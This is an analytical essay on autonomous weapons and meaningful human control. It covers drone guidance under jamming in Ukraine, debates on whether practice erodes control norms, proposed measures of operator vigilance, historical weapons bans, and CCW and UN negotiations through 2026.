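In the war in Ukraine, where both sides are under pressure, jamming can disrupt human control of weapons. Pilots steer many of the small attack drones there using live video from the drone's camera. The picture often breaks up near the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and nears the jammers protecting its target.

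Machine guidance in the final approach is meant to solve this problem. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the vehicle in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. The pilot still chose the target and decided to attack, so the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive.

The pilot loses some of the power to call off the attack. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. In that time the vehicle's crew might climb out to surrender, or smoke might hide the vehicle and the software might fix on a similar one nearby. If the link has failed, nobody can intervene. Artillery crews already face this limitation because they cannot recall a shell, but a pilot with a working link does not.

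Claims about drones that find their own targets need more caution. A manufacturer that advertises "target recognition" might mean software that draws boxes around vehicles for a pilot to choose from, or software that attacks one without the pilot's approval. A video of a successful strike looks the same in both cases. A captured drone's software or flight records would be much better evidence. Bondar and Mande think nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, which fits the first meaning better than the second, although their paper is inconsistent about Russia.

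Both armies often change their radio frequencies, jammers and software, sometimes within weeks, so a guidance system that worked last month may fail against new jammers. The pace of change leaves little time for the rigorous and realistic testing that the American directive calls for, and an army that is losing vehicles every day will be tempted to skip some of it.

But armies can sometimes defeat jamming without making their drones more autonomous. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands without a radio signal. The cable can snag and limits where the drone can go, but the pilot keeps control until impact.

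### Whether habit can lower the standard

Bode and Huelss argue that standards form in practice. If they are right, design choices affect more than individual weapons. For example, if engineers build a display that gives the operator ten seconds to decide, and crews train with it, ten seconds becomes normal. Diplomats who later try to define meaningful control then have to argue against an established practice.

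*Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, a book chapter from E-International Relations, develops the argument with air defence as its main example. It cites a count of at least 154 weapons systems in use with autonomous features that support some part of the targeting process. One of the most demanding for its crew is the Russian S-400, which can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, too many for anyone to examine carefully.

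In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado after mistaking the aircraft for an Iraqi missile that homes in on radars. The system was nearly autonomous, but a person had to make the final decision to launch. E-International Relations argues that the crew had no good reason to use their authority to refuse, because they lacked the information they needed to doubt the system's output.

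The chapter also claims that nobody questioned the Patriot's use over such incidents, and infers that people accepted this low level of control. Yet it cites a Pentagon advisory panel that found Patriots in Iraq had been given too much autonomy, which is a complaint about the standard of control. This suggests that practice can lower the standard for a while without determining what people consider right.

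Famous incidents also don't show how often operators catch a machine's mistakes, or whether they do so less often than they used to. The chapter mentions the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew and its Aegis combat system failed to work together properly, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly doubted a computer warning of a nuclear attack. These cases show only that a person in the loop can fail or succeed.

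Air defence is also a special case, because the short time between detection and impact leaves operators little choice but to decide quickly. Bode's 2025 findings on loitering munitions and command software make the argument less dependent on air defence.

Remotely piloted drones changed how governments justified killing. Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, argues that states with armed drones adopted broader interpretations of self-defence. Some claimed a right to attack people in another country if its government was "unwilling or unable" to deal with them. The law already allowed force in self-defence and left room for interpretation, so these states could present the new practice as an application of existing law.

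This is a plausible case of technology changing a standard, but drones were not the only cause. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States would probably have wanted to pursue terrorists abroad even without drones, which made doing so cheaper and safer for its own forces. To separate the effect of drones from that of the terrorist threat, researchers would have to compare states that faced similar threats, some with drones and some without.

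In *Norms are what machines make of them*, Huelss says he thinks weapons technology also affects what people see as a normal situation, since an operator judges a scene that software has already sorted and labelled. Even fairly simple drones do this, so control could weaken long before weapons become fully autonomous. His article is theoretical. An experiment that showed operators the same scene with and without the labels would test his argument well.

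Sherman objects that this argument confuses habits with norms. He borrows the political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between beliefs about what people ought to do and how people in a given role usually behave. A crew that approves attacks in ten seconds because the display allows only ten has a habit rather than a norm, unless its members think ten seconds is enough or would blame a colleague who insisted on more. Sherman also complains that Bode and Huelss overlook people's deliberate reasons for creating autonomous weapons.

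Part of this disagreement is about the word "norm". Bode deliberately includes what people perceive as normal, whereas Sherman requires a moral "ought". Sherman is right that hurried crews may privately think the arrangement is wrong. But human control can shrink whether or not anyone approves, so his objection does not refute the more important part of the argument.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. If crews merely have a habit, a better display or a longer minimum time for decisions might be enough to change it. If officers have come to believe that good practice requires only a quick approval, they may resist such changes and would have to be persuaded first. Interviews with crews about decisions they regretted would help show which is true.

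### Faster policy and fewer outside checks

Official policy increasingly favours speed. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the removal of unnecessary barriers. The order need not weaken human control if it removes only requirements that delay weapons without protecting anyone, so its effect depends on which barriers officials consider unnecessary.

Testing is the most important safeguard to watch, because the American standard of human judgement relies heavily on confidence in how a weapon will perform. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to justify steep cuts to the Pentagon's directorate of operational test and evaluation. They also objected that he had classified its weapons reports, which used to be public, Defense Daily reported.

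Congress created the directorate in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons, including M-16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. It reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, so it does not depend on the officers whose programmes it examines. This independence is especially valuable for autonomous weapons, because a programme office has more reason to report that its software finds targets accurately than to investigate whether tired operators notice its mistakes.

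Warren and Norcross are critics of the administration, and their letter does not identify an unsafe autonomous weapon that the smaller directorate missed. The armed services also run their own tests. But classification makes it harder for anyone outside the government to learn how much human control a weapon allows in practice, so if control were shrinking, the public might not find out until after an accident.

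The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons was about another outside check, the conditions in a supplier's contract. These conditions give someone outside the chain of command a say in how far software may replace human decisions, and an officer in a hurry cannot waive them.

There are good arguments against giving a company this power. Voters cannot remove its managers, and a government might reasonably want to decide for itself how to defend the country. The Pentagon could also turn to a supplier that asks for no such condition. Still, the dispute shows that officials were willing to punish a supplier for insisting on a limit, which may discourage other companies from asking for one. It is not evidence that officials had put the company's models into a weapon that chose its own targets.

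### Reasons control might survive

Armed forces have their own reasons to keep people involved, such as the fear of killing their own side. Patriot missiles killed allied airmen in 2003, and pilots who have to fly near an automated air defence have a strong interest in how it identifies targets. Commanders will also be reluctant to rely on a weapon if they cannot predict what it will attack. Such concerns can change a weapon, as when the Royal Air Force asked for a version of the Brimstone missile that let a person select the target.

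An air force can make a weapon less dangerous to its own aircraft by having them broadcast a coded signal that identifies them as friendly, but a farmer driving a lorry has no such signal. The soldiers who use a weapon could therefore come to trust it while it remains dangerous to civilians.

Public criticism can also help preserve human control. In 2019 press reports suggested that ATLAS, a US Army programme to put AI into the targeting systems of combat vehicles, would turn tanks into autonomous weapons. The Army clarified that the crew would still decide whether to fire. Sherman was unimpressed, because the technical gap between such a system and full autonomy was small. He expected restraints of this kind to fade quickly in a war against a less scrupulous enemy.

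Seven years after the ATLAS controversy, the Air Force made the same commitment about its new drones, a much larger programme. This suggests that the restraint has lasted, at least as an official position. However, Sherman's prediction is about a war with a capable rival, so a test in the Mojave Desert cannot refute it.

People also lacked full control before AI. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers for the US Army, describe several failures of ordinary command. In 2015 American forces bombed a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Poor intelligence and communication had led them to mistake it for a Taliban target. Better software might have warned them that the building was a hospital.

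Madison and colleagues hope that AI will help commanders make more and better decisions by sorting information and suggesting plans. They also warn that people could end up supervising suggestions they do not understand. The systems they propose do not exist yet, so their paper has no measurements of either effect.

The army practice of "back briefing" could be useful for autonomous weapons. Subordinates explain to their commander in detail how they intend to carry out an order, and the commander corrects any misunderstanding before they begin. A drone could do something similar by displaying the area it will search, the kinds of object it will treat as targets and what it will do if it loses contact. This would take some time before launch but none during the attack. It would not help with events that nobody foresaw, such as civilians entering the area later.

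### Measuring human control

Madison and colleagues take a list of features of meaningful human control from Boutin and Woodcock. People should understand how the system works in its surroundings, be able to monitor its reliability and find it usable. They should also set explicit rules for its use, define its mission precisely and judge whether an attack is lawful. The list is a sensible guide for designers, but researchers need figures they can compare over time to find out whether control is shrinking.

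| Measure | Sign of shrinking control | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time an operator has to decide, and time actually used | Both fall while the decisions stay equally difficult | A clearer display also helps people decide faster |
| Share of deliberately planted errors that operators reject | Operators catch fewer of them | An exercise lacks the fear and fatigue of combat |
| Weapons per supervisor | The number rises and each weapon still needs as many decisions | Most of the weapons may be idle |
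| Time between the last human input and impact | It grows for weapons that search for mobile targets | A long flight to a fixed bunker may be harmless |
| Attempts to abort that succeed | Operators fail to stop attacks more often | Operators may attempt to abort only in the hardest cases |

The rate at which operators refuse the software's suggestions is almost useless by itself as a measure of human control. If operators approve 99 per cent of suggestions, they may have stopped thinking, or the software may be right 99 per cent of the time. To distinguish the two, researchers have to know which suggestions were wrong.

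Suppose an exercise includes 200 suggested targets, of which 20 are deliberate mistakes, such as ambulances. A bored operator refuses 20 suggestions at random. On average, only two of those will be mistakes, so the operator approves the other 18 mistakes. A careful operator also refuses 20 suggestions, of which 18 are mistakes. Both have a refusal rate of 10 per cent, but the careful operator approves only two mistakes.

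Researchers could repeat the exercise with less time, more weapons per person or a weaker communications link to find when the careful operator starts to perform like the bored one. They could then compare that point with the conditions crews face in service. They could also repeat the exercise after each major software update. If operators caught 18 of the mistakes with one version and 11 with the next, the update would have weakened human control even though a person still approved every attack.

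The Pentagon could publish the results of such exercises without revealing how a weapon finds its targets. It would need to report how many mistakes operators caught, how much time they had and how many weapons they supervised. Combat records would be an important check on the exercises, especially records of attacks that an operator refused or tried to stop. Investigations normally begin with a strike that killed the wrong people, so they miss most cases in which human control worked.

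## Whether restraint can hold against the pursuit of advantage

If military practice tends to erode human control, governments that want to keep that control will need rules that hold even when a weapon looks useful. In 1928 the lawyer Morton Royse thought that the more effective a weapon was, the less likely states were to restrict it. If he was right, human control will survive only where autonomous weapons offer little military advantage.

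### Four weapons that states restricted

| Weapon | Expected military value | Substitutes | Ease of definition | Use before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets (1868) | Some, mainly against ammunition wagons | Ordinary bullets, larger shells | Easy: explosive projectiles under 400 grams | Very little |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Low | Ordinary weapons, lasers for aiming and measuring distance | Fairly easy: lasers designed to blind people permanently | None known |
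| Chemical weapons (1899, 1925, 1993) | Low in 1899, disputed since the First World War | High explosives | Hard: many toxic chemicals have civilian uses | None before the first ban, enormous before the second |
| Anti-personnel landmines (1997) | Moderate | Anti-vehicle mines, charges that a soldier sets off | Fairly easy: mines that a person sets off by stepping on or approaching them | Very widespread |

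Explosive bullets were originally meant to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 a newer type also exploded on hitting something soft, such as a person. Russia offered to give up explosive bullets if others did, and 19 states signed a declaration in St Petersburg in 1868. Britain relied on technology to make up for its small army, so it insisted on a clause that limited the ban to wars between the signatories. Britain therefore gave up the bullets only against enemies that had also given them up, and it remained free to use them in its colonies.

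The ban on blinding lasers also required military planners to give up little. Sweden and Switzerland proposed it in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Campaigners compared them with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two models for sale. The United States cancelled its own research programme, and later that year the CCW's members adopted a protocol that forbids using or transferring the lasers but not developing them.

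The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) presents this protocol as proof that acting early works. It does show that states can ban a weapon before anyone has suffered from it. But armed forces expected far less from blinding lasers than they now expect from autonomy, so the case also fits Royse's rule.

Restraint over chemical weapons has both failed and held. In 1899 many states renounced shells filled with poison gas, which did not exist yet. The American delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody could show they were inhumane. Armies still used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. A 1925 protocol banned its use again, though many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas, and a 1993 convention banned possession and set up inspections. In the Second World War, the European powers held large stocks but mostly refrained from using them against each other's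 armies. Fear of retaliation was probably an important reason, so restraint can sometimes hold because both sides have the weapon.

Millions of people had used landmines, and the weapons had a great many visible victims. When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on landmines in 1996 but stopped short of a ban, Canada led negotiations outside the convention that produced a treaty banning them within about a year. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined it.

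SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls the 2025 withdrawals from the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions unprecedented. Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions treaty took effect that March. Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland also decided to leave the landmine treaty because they felt threatened by Russia. They had followed the ban for years, but gave it up when they expected to need landmines against Russia, which had never accepted the treaty.

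The four successful bans suggest that a weapon's usefulness matters less than what an army would lose by giving it up. That loss depends on whether something else can do the same job and whether the enemy gives up the weapon too. But these cases cannot establish the pattern, because they leave out the weapons that states failed to restrict.

### Rules made before a weapon's first use

Restraint failed in the case of aerial bombing. In 1899 states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because they expected more accurate airships soon. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed renewing the ban. Britain, which had refused to accept the ban in 1899, now wanted to extend it because aircraft threatened its naval supremacy. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, and by the end of the First World War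 all the main belligerents had bombed cities. A commission of jurists drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but the powers concerned never adopted them. States did not agree on a general set of rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977.

Britain's change of mind is a correction to Royse. Britain supported a ban because it expected aircraft to be effective against Britain itself. A planner devoted to keeping his country's lead could want to stop a new weapon for the same reason.

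Before a weapon is first used, campaigners have no victims to point to, and a rule may cover too much or too little because nobody knows how the technology will develop. But armed forces have not yet built doctrine and careers around the weapon, and governments that are unsure whether they would gain from it may be easier to persuade.

An early rule can also have effects after it seems to have failed. In the 1890s Britain began making dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. It argued that the 1868 declaration did not apply because the bullets did not explode. Other governments used the wording of that declaration against Britain when they banned expanding bullets in 1899, and Britain accepted the ban in 1907. The air rules of 1923 were never ratified, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated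 them as customary law when it assessed the atomic bombings.

This history suggests that a definition or standard of human control over autonomous weapons that diplomats write now could become law after a future disaster, even if no treaty follows soon. That is a reason to keep drafting, but it offers little comfort about the near future. More than half a century passed between the 1923 draft and the 1977 rules, and bombing killed civilians on an enormous scale in the meantime. The argument also relies on failed rules that were later revived, and other failed rules may have had no effect.

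Some autonomous weapons are decades old. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, gives the example of the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo that homed in on German submarines by sound in 1943. It is too late to regulate all autonomy before its first use, but it may still be possible to do so for kinds that no army has used yet.

### Why autonomy may be harder to ban

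In 2021 Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier ones against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They concluded that campaigners were copying methods that did not suit autonomous weapons.

Autonomy is harder to ban than landmines because it is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often by changing its software, rather than a single object. It is also useful on land, at sea and in the air, whereas a landmine has one use. And because autonomous weapons had few known victims, campaigners had to rely on imagined future scenarios.

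Rosert and Sauer still favoured regulation. They recommended that campaigners argue from human dignity and seek a general duty to keep weapons under human control, which would not require a list of forbidden machines. They also thought campaigners should consider forums outside the CCW.

Older treaties partly answer the problem of definition. The landmine treaty bans mines that explode when a person steps on them, but does not ban similar charges that a soldier detonates by command. A rule on autonomous weapons would need a close variant of this distinction, which depends on who sets off the weapon. Toxic chemicals have many civilian uses, so the chemical weapons convention forbids them except for permitted purposes, such as industry and medicine. States can therefore regulate what people do with a technology without banning it.

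A requirement for human control is harder to verify than a ban on mines or chemical weapons. Inspectors can count mines and measure stocks of chemicals, but two drones that look identical may carry different software, and an air force could install the forbidden version after the inspectors have left. Neither the mine treaty nor the chemical weapons treaty solves this problem.

The lack of victims may matter less than Rosert and Sauer feared. The campaign against blinding lasers succeeded without victims, although few armies wanted that weapon. A massacre by an autonomous weapon would make the danger easier to explain, but by then several armies might depend on such weapons and be less willing to give them up.

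Autonomy has many military uses, which is a good argument against banning it entirely but a much weaker one against banning a single use. An army that needs software to shoot down missiles, for example, does not necessarily need software that selects people as targets.

### The diplomatic record

CCW members agreed on principles quickly but then progressed very slowly. In 2019 their expert group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. At the review conference in December 2021, members could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they gave the group the more modest task of formulating elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

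Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 152 for | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | 166 for | Talks in New York open to all states |
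| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Completion of the CCW's work on elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against | – | Negotiations on rules |

The committee figures for 2023 come from the United Nations. The later committee figures come from two Stop Killer Robots articles, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* gives the Assembly's first two totals, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the third. The 2026 count comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

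Small changes in these totals mean little. In 2024, for example, five more governments, including Botswana and Grenada, recorded a yes in the second vote than in the first. It matters more that support stayed at about the same level while the request in the resolutions grew from a report to negotiations. But the resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one without changing any of its weapons.

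In September 2026 the CCW's expert group finally agreed on a text. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that all 128 member countries accepted it, and that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The text contains elements of a possible instrument but leaves its legal status open, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

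Drafts that the chair circulated in 2025 would have prohibited weapons that nobody could use lawfully and set conditions for the rest, such as limits on the type of target and on the area and duration of an attack. The drafts partly specified what action the human control norm requires, which earlier declarations had left vague.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Around 100 countries backed binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Russia also dragged out the proceedings, according to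 The Guardian, as cited in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (LB.ua, 2026).

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate".

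Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. The mandate goes further than the previous one because the group must now develop an instrument, not only its elements. But the members must still decide by consensus in 2028, so any government that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again.

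### What the main governments want

The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution in 2023 and against it in October 2026. American officials have usually said that the existing law of war is sufficient. The National Security Commission on AI also opposed a ban because it expected Russia and China to break their promises. More recently, the United States has objected to international regulation as such. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before, and warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The reversal followed a change of president, which suggests that the American position depends partly on who governs and could change again.

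Russia has consistently opposed the resolutions. It argues that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that any discussion belongs in the CCW, where it can block a decision. It also has an interest in avoiding new limits while it fights a war in which both armies are automating their drones.

China abstained in 2023 and was not among the five opponents in October 2026. It has said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defines these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost none that an army would want, so China can appear cooperative while giving up little. Its position might also be a starting point for negotiation, because a government that accepts a ban in principle can argue about its scope.

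India voted against the 2023 resolution but was not among the opponents in 2026. Indian diplomats have argued that the CCW is the right forum and that a binding treaty would be premature. India has two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Pakistan, so it has reason to be wary of a rule that either might ignore.

The governments that want a treaty say that technology is developing faster than diplomacy and that machines cannot make the judgements the law of war requires. They also fear that armed groups and criminals will get the weapons. Most of them have no prospect of leading a race in military AI, so they would give up less under a treaty than the United States or China would. That interest does not make their reasons insincere. Britain had selfish reasons for opposing aerial bombing, but more restraint would still have saved lives.

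LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, although few armies need jam-resistant drones more urgently. Willingness to accept a protocol is not a promise to follow strict rules during the war, but it is evidence against the assumption that any country facing a dangerous enemy must reject all limits.

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) judges that the powers resisting regulation care most about innovation, military advantage and great-power status. Governments do divide roughly along the lines of the two norms, but they also divide largely by who expects to gain from the weapons. The division therefore cannot show whether the resisting governments act from duty or from interest.

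### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

Whether a planner who accepts the innovation norm could agree to a limit depends on what it would leave the planner free to do.

The approach with the most support would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want to prohibit those that target people and those whose behaviour people cannot predict or control. Commanders have little use for an unpredictable weapon, so the second prohibition should be fairly easy to accept if governments can agree on what counts as unpredictable. The ban on targeting people is harder to accept, because an army that expects to face large numbers of infantry under heavy jamming might find such weapons useful.

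A military planner would agree to limits on autonomous weapons only if the rules permitted defences against missiles and drones, and guidance that keeps steering towards a target a person has chosen. Both meet urgent military needs without software that hunts for people. Fibre-optic cables and better radio links can also replace some autonomy. The planner would also have to believe that these substitutes were good enough, and test results could help settle whether they are.

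Uncertainty about the future is harder to address. A planner might accept a ban for ten years but not forever, because nobody knows what an enemy will build. An expiry date would deal with this worry, but the ban on bombing from balloons had one and lapsed just as governments were becoming interested in bombing. It might be better for a ban to stay in force unless the parties agreed to change it, and for them to review it every few years.

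A treaty could also forbid use but allow research, as the blinding laser protocol does. This would satisfy the innovation norm almost completely. But if several countries had the weapons ready, a government that feared defeat could quickly break the ban. Fear of retaliation helped prevent gas warfare, but it might be a weaker deterrent with autonomous weapons if striking first could destroy much of the enemy's force.

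### Voluntary declarations

A declaration is the easiest form of restraint for a military planner to accept because it leaves the government free to change its mind. The American political declaration of 2023, for example, does not prohibit any weapon. A planner needs little more than flexible wording to accept such a text.

A government can easily declare principles for human control of weapons, but it can also revise them whenever it likes, so the declaration gives rivals little reason to hold back. Declarations would be more useful if governments published evidence with them, such as the rules under which a weapon may attack without further approval or the results of exercises that measure how often operators catch mistakes. Military planners would probably agree to publish this information only if rivals did the same and it did not help those rivals defeat the weapon.

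### A treaty outside the CCW

Governments that want binding rules could negotiate without the states that object, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could also use the General Assembly, which started the negotiations that produced the nuclear weapons ban treaty of 2017. Either route would prevent objecting states from vetoing a treaty, which could then set a stricter standard than the CCW is likely to produce.

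A treaty restricting autonomous weapons would not bind the countries that stayed out, which would probably include several leading developers. Supporters hope it would stigmatize the weapons even in those countries. Landmines provide some evidence for this. The United States did not join the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it hardly used them for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2024, however, it decided to supply them to Ukraine. The stigma seems to have discouraged their use without ruling it out in an emergency.

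Planners in Washington or Moscow could ignore such a treaty, so the more relevant planners are those in countries that might join, such as small members of an alliance. They would need to know that their country could still operate alongside allies who use autonomous weapons and defend itself against a neighbour outside the treaty. A right to withdraw would make joining easier, but as the Baltic states have shown, governments may use it just when the rule becomes a burden.

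### Limits between rivals

Rivals could also agree on narrow limits. This would deal most directly with a planner's fear of falling behind, because the planner's country would give up an option only if its main competitor did too. If the rival's decision depends on what the planner's country does, as in the earlier arms-race example, a shared limit could leave both countries better off.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to keep their warships and aircraft from manoeuvring dangerously near each other at sea, and neither had to scrap any ships. A modern equivalent might require uncrewed vessels to keep a set distance from the other side's ships and forbid them to open fire in peacetime without a human order. Planners would lose little, because an accidental battle would not serve their interests.

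Such an agreement would need to cover behaviour the other side can see. A satellite or patrol aircraft can locate a vessel, but outsiders cannot tell which version of its software is running. Limits on software would need some other way to detect cheating, such as tamper-resistant records of when a person approved an attack. Armed forces would be reluctant to let a rival inspect these records, so a trusted third party might have to do it after an incident.

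A limit of this kind is most promising for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use them. Military planners give up very little by accepting this limit, because automating the decision offers little advantage and could be catastrophic.

Even on nuclear weapons, governments are wary of formal commitments. In 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the opponents. Yet the American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They evidently accepted the basic principle but objected to something else about the resolution,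 so rivals may find it easier to agree on a limit in private talks than to accept the same one from the Assembly.
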